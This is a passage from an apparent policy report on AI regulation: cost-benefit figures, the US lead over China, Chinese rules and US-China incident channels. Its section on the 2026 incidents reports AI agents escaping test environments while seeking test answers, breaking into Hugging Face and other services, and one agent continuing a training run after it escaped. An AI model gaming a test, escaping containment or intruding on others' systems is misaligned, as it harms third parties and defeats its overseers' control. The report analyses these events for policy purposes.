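The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that a rule costs $5 billion a year and cuts by 30% the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm. If the chance without the rule is *P* a year, the rule prevents 0.3 × *P* × $1,000 billion of expected harm. It pays for itself if that exceeds $5 billion, which means

*P* > 5 / (0.3 × 1,000) ≈ 1.7%

At a yearly chance of 1%, the rule saves $3 billion and wastes the other $2 billion. At 3% it saves $9 billion. Each assumption moves the threshold:

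| Change to the example | Yearly chance above which the rule pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| The rule cuts the chance by only 10% | 5% |
| The rule costs $20 billion a year | 6.7% |
| The disaster does $10 trillion of harm | 0.17% |
| A developer pays for the same precautions but can lose only $200 billion | 8.3% |

The last row shows the judgment-proof problem again. If the chance is 4%, the precautions cost $5 billion a year and save society $12 billion. But they save the developer only $2.4 billion in expected damages, so it will not take them just to avoid a lawsuit. At any chance between 1.7% and 8.3%, waiting for liability to work leaves people less safe than they should be.

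Money is also a poor measure of harm that nobody can compensate. At about $13 million a life, roughly the figure American transport officials use, $1 trillion corresponds to some 77,000 deaths. The victims' families might reasonably want more protection than that sum suggests. Yet the calculation stops being useful if the total value placed on lives is too high. If each living person is valued at $13 million, a rule that cuts the chance of human extinction by 30% pays for itself even when the yearly odds of extinction are only about one in six million. Nobody can estimate odds that small, and at that valuation almost any rule looks justified, including one that makes matters worse.

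A more common problem is that experts disagree about *P*. Suppose half of them put it at 0.1% and half at 5%. The average is 2.55%, and the rule passes. If only one expert in five believes the higher figure, the average falls to about 1.1%, and the rule fails. The record of past disasters can't settle how much weight the worried minority deserves. The case for a cheaper rule depends less on this dispute. An incident-reporting duty that cost $50 million a year and cut the chance by 1% would be worth its cost at any *P* above 0.5%. It would pass on either of those averages, but not if everyone accepted the 0.1% figure.

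### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI's later technical report traced the behaviour to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

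The damage was modest for an attack that lasted about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The attacking models reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer content the attacking models accessed was five datasets apparently linked to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI also found that they had used four accounts on four other services.

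Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could not independently check what went wrong in the weeks before.

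California alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Non-public data could be anything from health records to unpublished web pages, so it is hard to tell from this description how much harm was done.

Disclosure of other incidents has been patchy. California claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases by mid-November. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and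 Google have disclosed breaches during their own tests, which supports his point. But if the problem is common to the industry, one company's promise to improve will not solve it.

### Early harm or successful correction

In one sense, harm has already begun. OpenAI lost control of its AI agents, which broke into someone else's systems. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint calls the hack "entirely foreseeable". A legislator who promised to act after the first real incident can no longer say that it hasn't happened.

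The incident also partly supports waiting. Hugging Face found and stopped the intruders, largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI isolated the internal prototype and tightened its security. Nobody died, and Hugging Face kept operating. If future accidents are like this one, people can learn from each and write better rules than they could have written in 2025.

A later episode is less reassuring. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI had improved its security since July, but detecting an escape quickly does little good if the agent can keep working afterward.

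A run of minor incidents is also weak evidence that the next will be minor. Suppose, generously, that none of 80 incidents did serious harm, and that each independently had the same chance of doing so. That chance could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 80 incidents would include about three serious ones on average. The real chance may be rising as the models improve, or falling as companies learn.

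OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that "might be the last one we get". That possibility is the strongest objection to learning from accidents, because a more capable model might hide its actions or do lasting damage before anyone noticed. The attack doesn't prove that this will happen. These models were trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from seeking power, although they also did things nobody had asked for or expected.

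METR has called for independent investigations into why models misbehave, including whether particular training runs taught them to and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Waiting for harm is easier to defend if someone can learn from the harm, and at present that depends largely on what the developer agrees to show.

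### The trial in laboratory biology

Evidence from biology is more comforting. In a randomised trial published in 2026, AI models did not turn beginners into capable biologists, as some people had expected they would. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group finished the core series, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

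The trial is a good reason to doubt confident claims about amateur bioweapons, and it supports waiting for evidence before restricting models because of biological risks. But it can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished that the comparison is imprecise, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack.

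The trial also used models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared, and finding out whether the answer had changed would take a new trial with months of laboratory work.

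## What domestic rules cost in the race with China

Estimating how much a domestic rule would set the United States back in the race with China starts with the size of the American lead. Most of the recent measurements put that lead between four and eight months, and much of the variation comes from what they compare.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this gap may not be the same as China's distance from the frontier.

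The estimated lag between open and closed models depends heavily on a statistical choice. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and treats an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch separately estimates for the frontier.

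A follower's lag is hard to measure partly because developers release models only every few weeks or months, so its score rarely matches that of any earlier leader. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst has to compare the follower with the leading model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth line drawn through all the leaders' scores.

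In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tests of particular hacking skills, but nearly seven on a simulated company network where an attack took 32 steps. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

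None of these figures measures the whole gap between the two countries. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of a model called gpt-oss, so the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States. AISI covered only cyber tasks and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The figures also mostly leave out unreleased models. OpenAI has built GPT-6.1 Astra but shelved it, so it does not count toward the measured American lead.

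Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often rent the open models from outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

Direct comparisons of American and Chinese models give somewhat longer leads. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, though its data end in late 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of which its developer could not have trained on. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tests. Four months is therefore a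 cautious estimate of the American lead, and seven is probably closer.

### The claim that the lead has gone

Other measures suggest hardly any lead is left. Stanford University's AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But a percentage lead can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores rise. In Epoch's May data, the best closed model scored 159.35 and the best open one 151.60, a difference of about 5% that amounts to more than six months of progress.

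Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the result as the end of the American advantage. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. In one test, which used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

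By late November the gap appeared to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese one scored 47. It estimates that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Part of the difference in scores comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

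The United States also has far more computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 times China's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts China's at about a tenth of America's, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). Surprisingly, this advantage gives the United States a lead of only about half a year. Diminishing returns explain some of this, since each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if American developers gave up half their compute, they would still be three doublings ahead. The other likely explanation is that Chinese developers benefit a lot from American progress, which directly affects how much a rule would set the United States back.

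### A delay and a slowdown

Suppose first that China advances at the same speed whatever the United States does, and that an American law requires six weeks of testing before each release. If developers keep working on their next model during testing, every American model reaches the public six weeks late, but the time between models stays the same. A four-month lead, about 17 weeks, would fall to 11 weeks and shrink no further, however long the rule stayed in force.

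A rule that slows the work itself keeps adding to its cost. If American progress becomes 10% slower, developers achieve in a year what would have taken them 10.8 months before, so they lose 1.2 months every year. A four-month lead then lasts 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3 years. More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the one-off delay is *d* months and the rule slows progress by a fraction *r*, the lead after *t* years is

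*L* − *d* − 12*rt*

With no one-off delay, the lead would last this long:

| Slowdown | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 years | 11.7 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 25% | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |

A law that imposed both the six-week test and the 10% slowdown would use up a four-month lead in about 2.2 years.

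Part of the six-week delay becomes an ongoing slowdown rather than a one-off if the same engineers and chips have to do both the testing and the development. The same happens if the law stops a company from using a model internally during the tests, because developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones. If a regulator falls behind and the six weeks become twelve, the lead shrinks by another six weeks.

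Even so, most binding rules that governments have adopted belong near the top of the table or above it. Sacks says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If he is right, that is a reason to write rules whose delay doesn't grow.

### Whether China would slow down too

All of this assumes that China's pace is independent of America's. But according to the analysis that ChinaTechNews summarised in September, America pulls China along like a speedboat pulling a water skier. Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, so if America slows down, China does too. This comparison assumes that China can't make progress on its own, which is the point in dispute.

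ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US in AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes much more than distillation. Chinese developers can also copy efficiency gains that American developers have already proved, train on similar data more cheaply, read American researchers' blog posts, or benefit from spies.

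On this account, a rule that delays releases might barely reduce the American lead over China. Suppose that Chinese developers gain six months by learning from American models, and that American companies hold back each model for six extra months. Chinese developers would then have six months' fewer new models to learn from, so the lead may hardly change. Limits on inputs such as compute would have a larger effect, and ChinaTalk expects them to erase part of the lead, though probably not all of it.

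A rough model illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose Chinese developers would advance at 70% of the American speed on their own and gain the other 30% by learning from a frontier seven months ahead. Suppose also that this help shrinks in proportion to the gap, because a follower who has almost caught up has little left to copy. If the United States slows by 10%, the gap narrows until the help has fallen from 30% to 20%. The lead then holds steady at two thirds of its original length, or about 4.7 months. If Chinese developers could instead match the original American speed without this help, the same slowdown would erase the lead in under six years.

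The result depends heavily on how fast Chinese developers could advance without American work. If they could manage 90% of the American speed alone, a 10% slowdown would eventually erase the American lead. At 70%, they would still overtake the United States if it slowed by more than 30%, because they would then be faster even without its help. A long pause therefore remains risky even if Chinese developers depend heavily on American work.

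### How much China depends on American work

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is the link that people discuss most, and there is suggestive evidence that it matters. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. Kimi K3 is weak in cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies restrict what their models tell customers about hacking, and a model trained on another's answers will learn less in areas where the other refuses to answer. But several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

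The effect of distillation is also hard to separate from that of chip supply. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because American rules made it harder to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. If Chinese models fall nine months behind, either cause could explain it.

This argument is weaker for theft, because a release delay does not stop it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He did not need to wait for Google to release anything. Six extra weeks of testing also give a thief six more weeks to steal a model before its release, so a testing rule works better alongside rules on securing model weights.

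Published research helps both sides. Chinese developers read American papers, and American engineers have read DeepSeek's detailed descriptions of many of its methods. If the United States fell behind, its companies could learn from Chinese work in the same way, as long as Chinese developers kept publishing it. Losing the lead would therefore be somewhat less final than it sounds.

There is also good evidence that China can progress on its own. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work. DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips and is now adapting its software to run on Huawei chips. Kimi K3's success in front-end coding also weakens the water-skier comparison, because a company that only copied American models would have trouble beating them at anything.

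Chinese developers could probably keep going alone, but more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says it is unclear how a slowdown would change the balance. A legislator should therefore not count on China slowing down, but has no reason to assume that its developers are completely independent. The table above gives the pessimistic end of the range.

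### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026 after their models broke into outside systems during tests. No one appears to have published an estimate of how these pauses changed the US lead over China.

Such an estimate would be very hard to make. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a two-week halt in all American progress would lower the frontier by about half a point. Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models had a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, so even the effect of a two-month halt, a little over 2 points, could be too small to detect. The real effect would be smaller still, because other American companies continued their work and a company can pause one project while its other teams keep working.

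Events after the pauses don't support the fear that any pause gives China the lead. Chinese models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October, and by late November they seemed to be falling further behind. But the chip shortage and the defences against distillation could have hidden a disadvantage caused by the pauses, so the episode doesn't show that pausing is harmless.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the first kind of rule than the second. Customers went without a model, but OpenAI kept whatever its researchers had learned from building it.

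### What compliance has cost

The direct cost of following a rule is easier to estimate than the rule's effect on the race. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year and a new law requires it to employ 100 more people at $500,000 each. That would cost $50 million, or 0.5% of its spending. If its progress slowed by the same 0.5%, it would lose about two days a year. Even two extra compliance staff would be a serious burden for a company with ten engineers, which is one reason California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for large developers.

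Published estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act mostly predate its rules on general-purpose models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies help fund, predicted that the draft Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had estimated the draft's costs for the European Commission replied that the prediction misused their figures, partly by assuming that companies did not already do anything the law would require. There seems to be no good measurement yet of what the final Act has cost a frontier developer.

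The economist Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors measured the effects of a comparable law, the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterwards and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have deserved to go, and a small app maker is very different from OpenAI. Still, the study suggests that the largest loss from a rule can be products that nobody launches, which don't appear in any company's compliance budget. American companies have kept some AI models out of Europe, which is a loss of this kind, although it mainly affects Europeans and hardly changes who leads at the frontier.

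The law professor Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules usually help innovation, but the paper's evidence only partly supports this. In a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risks, 67% of participants said that it streamlined their work, but the framework is voluntary and they had chosen to take part. A study of financial start-ups found 15% more funding for firms in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision, but this is weak evidence about the effects of strict duties. Abiri also cites 80% growth in European AI investment, but the figure comes from a report on 2024, before the AI Act's main duties began. These figures are enough to reject the idea that all regulation drives investors away, but they don't establish that regulation speeds up research.

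American companies could also lose customers because of domestic rules, and China would gain if those customers switched to its models. But price seems to matter much more to customers than a few weeks' delay in a model's release. When Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop, the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, revenue that American companies lost under a slowdown would also not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

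### Whether the race has a finish line

Some critics reject the comparison with China altogether. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and officials use the threat from China to justify a programme most Americans dislike. It quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, as saying that people will have "far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Karp's company profits from that belief, but that doesn't make it false. A government that fell well behind in military AI would have a real problem.

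Abiri makes a better argument, accepting that national security matters but questioning whether speed provides it. Politicians who would drop safety rules to win assume that the winner keeps the lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, a country that drops safety rules to gain one makes a permanent sacrifice for it. The argument is also uncomfortable for supporters of regulation, because if capabilities spread that quickly, an American rule can only briefly delay a dangerous one.

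Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer, and that the policies implied a bigger lead was always better. Qian thinks the difficulty is partly psychological. Benchmarks have consistently put China behind, yet each new Chinese success in another area, relevant or not, makes Americans feel they are about to lose. A government that never says what lead it needs can always postpone regulation until it is further ahead.

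A lead can be valuable even if the race has no finish line. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for cyber defenders, and six months to prepare is worth having every year. Amodei wants to slow down but accepts that democracies can do so only by as much as their lead allows. A lead could also become decisive, and no measurement so far can rule that out. If AI takes over most AI research, the country with the better models would improve them faster, and a gap of a few months might grow.

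Officials who take this reply seriously could still answer Qian's question with a number. If they decided that defenders needed at least three months, they could give up four months of a seven-month lead. Even if China's pace were fully independent, those four months would cover a six-week test before every release and a little over two years of 10% slower progress. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself within those two years would want to keep more of the lead, but would also have the strongest reason to want the tests.

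## Whether China and Russia can be bound

China requires companies to have regulators check a new chatbot before offering it to the public, although Trump says the country has no guardrails on AI. US federal law has no such requirement. Beijing can clearly control its AI developers, but it is less clear whether it would limit the work that worries people most, or promise other countries that it would. Russia is a different problem because it builds much weaker models and has been more hostile to international rules on military AI.

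### China's own rules

China requires safety checks on some AI services under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, its provider must assess its safety and file the results with the regulator. The CAC said 302 services had completed this process by the end of 2024.

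A 2024 technical document set out the test. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of these questions acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

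These tests would catch a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, but would probably miss a model that breaks into other companies' computers. The document tells developers to pay attention to AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps to make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. The Interim Measures also exempt AI research and development that is not offered to the public. If a Chinese laboratory's models escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, the Measures would probably not apply.

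China's later rules also deal mostly with content and users. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata, and online platforms have had to check for them. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user talked of suicide. These rules are binding and apply before harm occurs, and some go further than American law, but they are meant to protect chatbot users rather than to prevent AI developers from endangering the wider world.

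Enforcement is often quick and rarely involves a court. Regulators can demand information about a model's training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend a service. The CAC said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body published in September 2025, covers the risks that people could lose control of AI and that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it is not binding. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 directs the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks, but does not specifically require developers to test for them.

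China already has a regulatory system it could use for dangerous models, but has mostly used it for other purposes. Adding a test for hacking skills to the existing assessment would be a small administrative change. An agreement that only required each government to test models before release would therefore require less change from Beijing than from Washington, which would need a new law.

The same political system makes a Chinese promise harder to trust. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's incidents comes from a lawsuit by a US state, journalists, and investigators the company let in. If a Chinese state laboratory broke an agreement, no provincial prosecutor would sue it and no Chinese newspaper would be free to report the breach.

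The ozone treaty offers some encouragement. After scientists traced the banned CFC emissions to eastern China, Beijing tightened its enforcement, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. But in that case private factories had broken Chinese law, and foreign monitoring stations could detect the gas. A secret government project to train an AI model would be much harder to detect, and the officials responsible for stopping it might have ordered it themselves.

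### Company pledges and the pace of development

Chinese developers have made some voluntary promises. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. The signatories promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance to have safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and protect their data and infrastructure. Neither set of promises has penalties, so both deserve the same scepticism as the White House accord.

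The claim that China officially refuses to slow AI development rests mainly on Trump's word. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both this and Xi's statement at the White House that AI's development must always stay under human control. Xi did not say how fast AI should develop, and a government could promise human control whatever pace it chose.

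China's domestic policy is to expand the use of AI. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing is unlikely to slow down by itself. But we can't infer much from this about whether it would accept a limit that also bound the United States, because the Trump administration opposes such limits and does not appear to have offered one.

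### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) judged that the summit had helped move the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, is more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for talks.

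In July, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for it because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Some people in each country seem to think that offering to talk is a sign of weakness.

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, used those meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents. Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed.

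The Chinese and American accounts of the agreement are similar. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight items. In it, the two sides agree to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two things but uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" throughout. The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American one "by November 2026".

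The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not explicitly confirm this, saying only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The wording would matter a good deal if the governments ever negotiated a limit on "superintelligence", because Trump applies the term to AI in general.

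China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later gave a fuller account in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He says the leaders agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". The second point reads like a complaint about American chip controls.

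Beijing sounds more willing than Washington to accept global rules. In October Wang called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "globalist regulation". But Wang named no limit that China would accept, and Beijing risks little by calling for rules while it can count on the United States to reject them.

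### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent set out the American plans in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, and that their interests would not always coincide. These are sensible subjects, but exchanging best practices does not oblige either country to follow them.

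A week later nobody had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or how a government should respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the subjects Bessent had mentioned. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

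If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese government server, Beijing would see an intrusion from American addresses and might assume that an intelligence agency was behind it. A prompt call from Washington would help if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation. But in July, OpenAI took days to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so Washington could not have given a warning in time.

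Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in the other country would be a likely trigger for a warning. He said each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

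Triolo's point means that part of the China objection also applies to the United States. It has no federal duty to report AI incidents, and California decided that its own law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Unless Washington requires reports at home, it may have little to tell Beijing. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, though those rules concern damage to an operator's own systems more than damage its AI does elsewhere.

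Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He told a panel, in remarks reported by VOA, that cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expected talks to help each government understand the risks.

### Shenzhen and the human in the loop

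Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a machine-assisted Head Topics digest of two Singaporean reports. China's account did not mention chips, and the White House had not yet published its own. According to the digest, the two sides also agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism for reporting incidents. They had promised in September to establish a channel, so if the digest is accurate, they had done less by then than that promise suggested.

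The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives only Bessent's account. China's reported call for human control is much more general than the agreement he described.

Bessent also varied his description of the understanding, speaking first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". These wordings could lead to very different rules. If a general approves an operation and AI then chooses every target, a human has been involved in the launch but perhaps not in the decisions that kill people. Neither government has published a definition.

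A firmer precedent came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly. That statement was narrower and had no means of verification either. Both countries would probably want to keep such decisions in human hands anyway, so they give up little by promising it, which also makes the promise more believable.

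| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September; Bessent expects prompt warnings | Agreed in September |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects to exchange best practices | Absent from the September summary |
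| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed | A general call for human control of AI |
| Limits on training, or inspections | None announced | None announced |

It is also unclear whether the governments have held a formal session of the dialogue since September. On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, they had not announced a separate date for the exchange due that month. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The governments also appear to be waiting until then to finalise tariff cuts and decide the future of the trade truce, which would leave the leaders less time for AI.

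### Russia's models and its votes

Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". But Russia's two main AI developers, Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, are far behind the leading American and Chinese companies, and Western sanctions stop them from buying advanced chips openly.

Yandex's largest publicly ranked supercomputer, which it revealed in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. If each sustains about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, the machine would take around 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

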